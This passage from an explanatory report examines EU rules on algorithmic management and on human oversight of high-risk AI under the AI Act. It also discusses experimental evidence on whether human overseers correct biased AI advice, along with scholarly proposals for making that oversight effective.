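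Another difficulty, according to Bot Populi, is that Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems and how far these affect their work without specifying what the disclosure must contain. Platforms need not disclose a system's objectives, for example. A rider might learn that software allocates orders but not that it favours riders who never refuse one.

### Employers, unions and the Quality Jobs Act

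Algorithmic management has spread far beyond platforms. An OECD survey of 6,047 managers, cited by Wolters Kluwer, found that on average 79% of managers in the European countries surveyed, and 90% in the United States, worked in firms with at least one algorithmic management tool. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a lower figure for the EU from an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, in which 42% of small and medium-sized firms and mid-caps used AI or algorithmic management. The gap is probably due to differences in firm size and in what counted as a tool. Most of the workers concerned fall outside both the Platform Work Directive and Convention No. 193.

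In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for workers in general. Among other things, Parliament wanted people, not software, to decide on matters such as dismissal and pay. The Commission had already begun consulting the social partners on a planned Quality Jobs Act, which was to cover algorithmic management. It replied to Parliament in March 2026, between the two rounds of consultation.

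Employers doubt that a new law is necessary. The Employers' Group in the EESC had already argued, in its counter-opinion on AI at work, that the EU should enforce the laws it has. A tool that plans shifts may fall under the GDPR, under health and safety law, which obliges employers to assess all risks to their workers, and under the AI Act's duties for workplace systems. Another law could add more definitions and paperwork, and a small firm without a legal department might give up a useful tool to avoid them. The fine on Uber supports part of this argument, because the Dutch authority imposed it under the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

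It also shows how long enforcement can take. The fine came eight years after the earliest conduct in the case, and Uber's appeal is still pending. Even perfect enforcement would leave gaps. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer may avoid it by involving a person, even one strongly influenced by the software's recommendation. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets, and that the AI Act misses tools outside its definition of AI.

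The unions want binding rules, and much of the argument is about whether workers should have a right to be consulted or a right to bargain. An employer can decide alone after consulting workers, but in bargaining it needs the union's agreement or must face whatever pressure the union can apply. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, and that bargaining should cover both its introduction and its design. Workers could then bargain over whether to adopt a system at all, a question that had dropped out of the Global Commission's formula. An employer can reasonably object that it, not the union, bears the loss if competitors adopt a better tool during long negotiations.

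The best evidence in the dispute is an OECD experiment in three German firms, cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. This weakens the fear that involving workers makes firms less efficient. But the firms only consulted their workers, so the result can't show that bargaining would have done better. Three firms in a country with a long tradition of works councils are also weak evidence for a rule covering all of Europe.

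In its 2026 opinion, the EESC tries to accommodate both sides. It backs Parliament's request for a law on algorithmic management and sees an opportunity to extend the principles of the Platform Work Directive to all workers. But it wants a thorough assessment of existing law first, full enforcement of the GDPR and the AI Act, and no overlapping instruments.

The Quality Jobs Act may determine how much of this becomes law. According to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the second consultation ran until 28 September 2026 and also covered health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. In August it was still unclear whether the Commission would propose one directive or several instruments, or act in all five areas. On 7 December Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that trade unionists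 were asking the Commission to rework the law, which it was due to publish on 15 December. Parliament and the national governments would then have to agree on it.

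## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the evidence on human overseers

The Quality Jobs Act is still a plan, but the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, and this duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Act splits responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. According to VDE, a German technology association, a deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. If a retailer buys a hiring tool from a software company, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The job applicants are neither, and Article 14 gives them no part in overseeing the tool.

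A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, when AI serves as a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. A system on the Annex III list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider decides this itself, but must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.

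### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web copy of the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, has five paragraphs. The first requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under this wording, oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Overseers therefore have to catch the errors that better data and testing did not remove, which are probably harder than average to spot.

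Article 14(3) requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that flags uncertain cases, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reader for every rejection. The 2019 Ethics Guidelines called for more testing and stricter governance where there was less oversight. Article 14 doesn't let testing and governance make up for less oversight, and it requires more oversight as autonomy grows, although fast, autonomous systems are often the hardest to oversee.

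The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect and deal with anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
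- (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Item (b) is oddly modest, since a person can be aware of a bias and still have it.

The last paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks let fewer false matches through. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both (0.2 times 0.2). If the second person just trusts the first, the figure stays at 20%. If both see the same high confidence score from the software, the figure will probably be somewhere between 4% and 20%.

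This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. False matches in these areas can be among the most damaging.

### Whether to use the system at all

Two recitals in the Act's preamble connect these rules with the 2019 Guidelines. According to *Recital 7* (European Commission), the rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) refers to the Guidelines' seven principles and describes human agency and oversight as meaning that AI is "a tool that serves people" and that humans can appropriately control and oversee it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. Neither recital mentions human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or human-in-command, and Article 14 doesn't require any of the three by name.

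Item (d) comes closest to human-in-command. It repeats the Guidelines' example of not using AI in a particular situation, but omits the system's wider effects on society, which the Guidelines include. It also gives the power to the overseer the deployer has chosen. For example, a recruiter may disregard the software's ranking of an unusual applicant. Read literally, item (d) would let her do this for every applicant, but an employer who has paid for the tool would presumably replace her as overseer. The article assumes that someone has already decided to use the system.

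Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), repeats all three definitions from 2019 in its guidance, translating the last as "human command". It explains item (d) as letting people decide when and how to use the system, but the measure it recommends for item (d) is "Governance Human in/on the loop", which reduces command to supervision.

Other articles deal more directly with the earlier decision about whether to use AI. Article 5 bans some uses, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring workers' emotions. These bans have applied since February 2025. Two more, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers have settled Muller's "if" for these uses, but the list is short, and deployers decide about any use that isn't on it.

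The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This duty to suspend gives human-in-command some legal force, because it applies to the whole system and not just one output. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the article doesn't require them to ask for agreement or an opinion.

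Some deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, they describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the risks materialise. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Of all the steps in the Act, this is where a deployer is most likely to ask whether it should use the system at all.

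Article 27's duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city council that ranks job applicants with AI must do the assessment, but an ordinary retailer using the same software need not. Article 27 does not require a deployer to abandon a system when the results are bad, or to wait for the authority's approval. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article on public-sector deployers, argues that these assessments are a minimum and that member states' authorities may therefore scrutinise systems more rigorously before deployment.

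### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Most of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026, a date that older guides to the Act still give. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

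Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. This is a fair reason, since a company can hardly design for "effective" oversight if nobody has specified what that means. But the delay also affects which systems the rules cover. The high-risk rules will apply to a system launched before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly, and further copies of the same type and model share the exemption. So an employer could buy an older hiring tool in 2028 and owe none of the duties in Articles 14 and 26, as long as the provider doesn't change the design significantly. Providers update software often, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

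The Omnibus also softened the Act's general rule on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers be competent and trained.

One of the missing standards is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still under development when Spain's AESIA revised its non-binding guide in December 2025. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so this standard may influence the design of oversight more than Article 14 does. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements and the deployer's duties. Until these texts are in place, AESIA's guide is one of the more concrete aids. Its most useful suggestion is a "forced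 error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives wrong outputs to test whether its users notice.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, tested whether people correct discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. A shorter conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives most of the numbers.

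The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The team used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The "fair" version used neither characteristic.

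In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done the sums or how much that applicant had repaid.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer discriminated against men but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

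The professionals often disregarded the AI's advice, a tendency Gaudeul and colleagues call algorithm aversion, so automation bias is not the explanation. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the AI's advice. A weak influence can still change the overall result if it pushes every decision in the same direction.

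The result raises a difficulty for Article 14 because the group with the generic AI had much of what the fourth paragraph requires. The researchers had warned participants that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, and participants were free to ignore the advice. But each participant saw only their own 12 choices, too few to reveal the bias that the researchers could see across all 5,724 choices the group made.

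This is limited evidence, because adding numbers is not much like a job, the human resources professionals earned about €6 each on average, and nobody had trained them as overseers. The pay scheme also rewarded performance rather than fairness, which gave them some reason to follow a discriminatory AI if they thought it accurate. But real employers often have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well.

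The researchers conclude that employers and banks should monitor the combined results of people and AI, review overrides for bias, and give employees data on their own decisions. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same institution, calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system.

Better explanations may not be a simple remedy either. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which people made simulated hiring decisions with biased AI recommendations. Some also saw counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the AI to recommend something else. The explanations changed how much people adopted the bias, so a provider should test how explanations affect decisions rather than assume they are neutral.

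Evidence from other fields is also mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. It also cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Overseers can therefore trust a system too little or too much, and a rule that warns only about automation bias addresses only excessive trust.

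### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't define the word. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition. They start from the aim of reducing risk and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if he or she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test.
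- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which boredom or exhaustion may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. This makes the worry about human scapegoats precise. A clerk who has three seconds per case and cannot see the underlying file lacks epistemic access, so she isn't morally responsible for the errors she misses, even if her job description says she is.

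Article 14's list doesn't fully cover these conditions. It mentions the system's output but not its input, although an overseer who can't see that the software misread a CV will struggle to see why the score is wrong. It names only automation bias among many relevant psychological effects. Sterz and colleagues also find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law regulates actions. That gap looks serious after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where the professionals could override the system and had a fair amount of information, but also had their own preferences and incentives.

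Such a conflict can arise in hiring, where a personnel manager may have to find the best candidates and also make sure that the software is fair. These duties clash if fairness means inviting people whom the software ranks lower. Giving the fairness duty to somebody else would help. Making overseers answer for their decisions can also help, but it may backfire if they have to file a report only when they override the system, because agreeing is then easier.

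Overseers may also stop paying attention when a system is reliable. An overseer who checks 200 outputs a day from a system that gets one in a thousand wrong will see, on average, one error in a five-day week. Letting her attention wander is then quite rational, and psychologists call the result "learned carelessness". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with known errors, which can keep people alert. It also says that overriding the system must not harm an overseer's career, as it could where an employer judges staff by the number of cases they process.

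Even when an overseer defers too much, this may be hard to prove in court. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proof requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, people disagree about what a fair outcome is, and it isn't clear whether the overseer has to accept the provider's idea of fairness. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable kind of proof for now. Such testimony is likely to be expensive for a rejected applicant.

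### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight, doubts the whole approach. As Sterz and colleagues summarise his argument, there is too little evidence that people can reliably supervise AI, so requiring human oversight may legitimise flawed systems. A government agency could introduce a poor risk-scoring tool and avoid the question of whether the tool is good enough to use by pointing to the official who reviews each score. Organisations often buy AI because they think it will decide better than their staff, yet they then appoint the same staff to catch its mistakes.

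Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight. This would shift the debate from the overseer's work to the decision to deploy the system, where it was under the human-in-command principle.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that dismissing oversight altogether would be wrong. In some studies, people did catch a machine's errors. Design can also help, for instance by having the overseer form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, so that the answer doesn't influence it. In another method, the software offers a short list of answers that very probably contains the right one. If the list has only one answer, the decision goes through automatically. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. For certain tasks, this method made people and software more accurate together.

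The reply shows that oversight can work, but Green seems right to object that organisations rely on it without knowing whether it does. The Joint Research Centre's participants were experienced professionals, and their freedom to override did not stop the discrimination. Better training and more authority might have changed that, but an employer can't assume so.

An employer can find out, at least in part, whether its overseers will catch an AI system's mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework whose first step is to write down the system's task, risks and degree of autonomy. One of its examples is software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100, where the main risk is unfair discrimination. Before using such software, an employer could hide 40 plainly wrong scores in a trial batch and give it to the recruiters who will act as overseers. If they catch 35, the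 employer has some evidence that the oversight works. If they catch only 10, it should redesign the overseers' job and test again, or not use the software.
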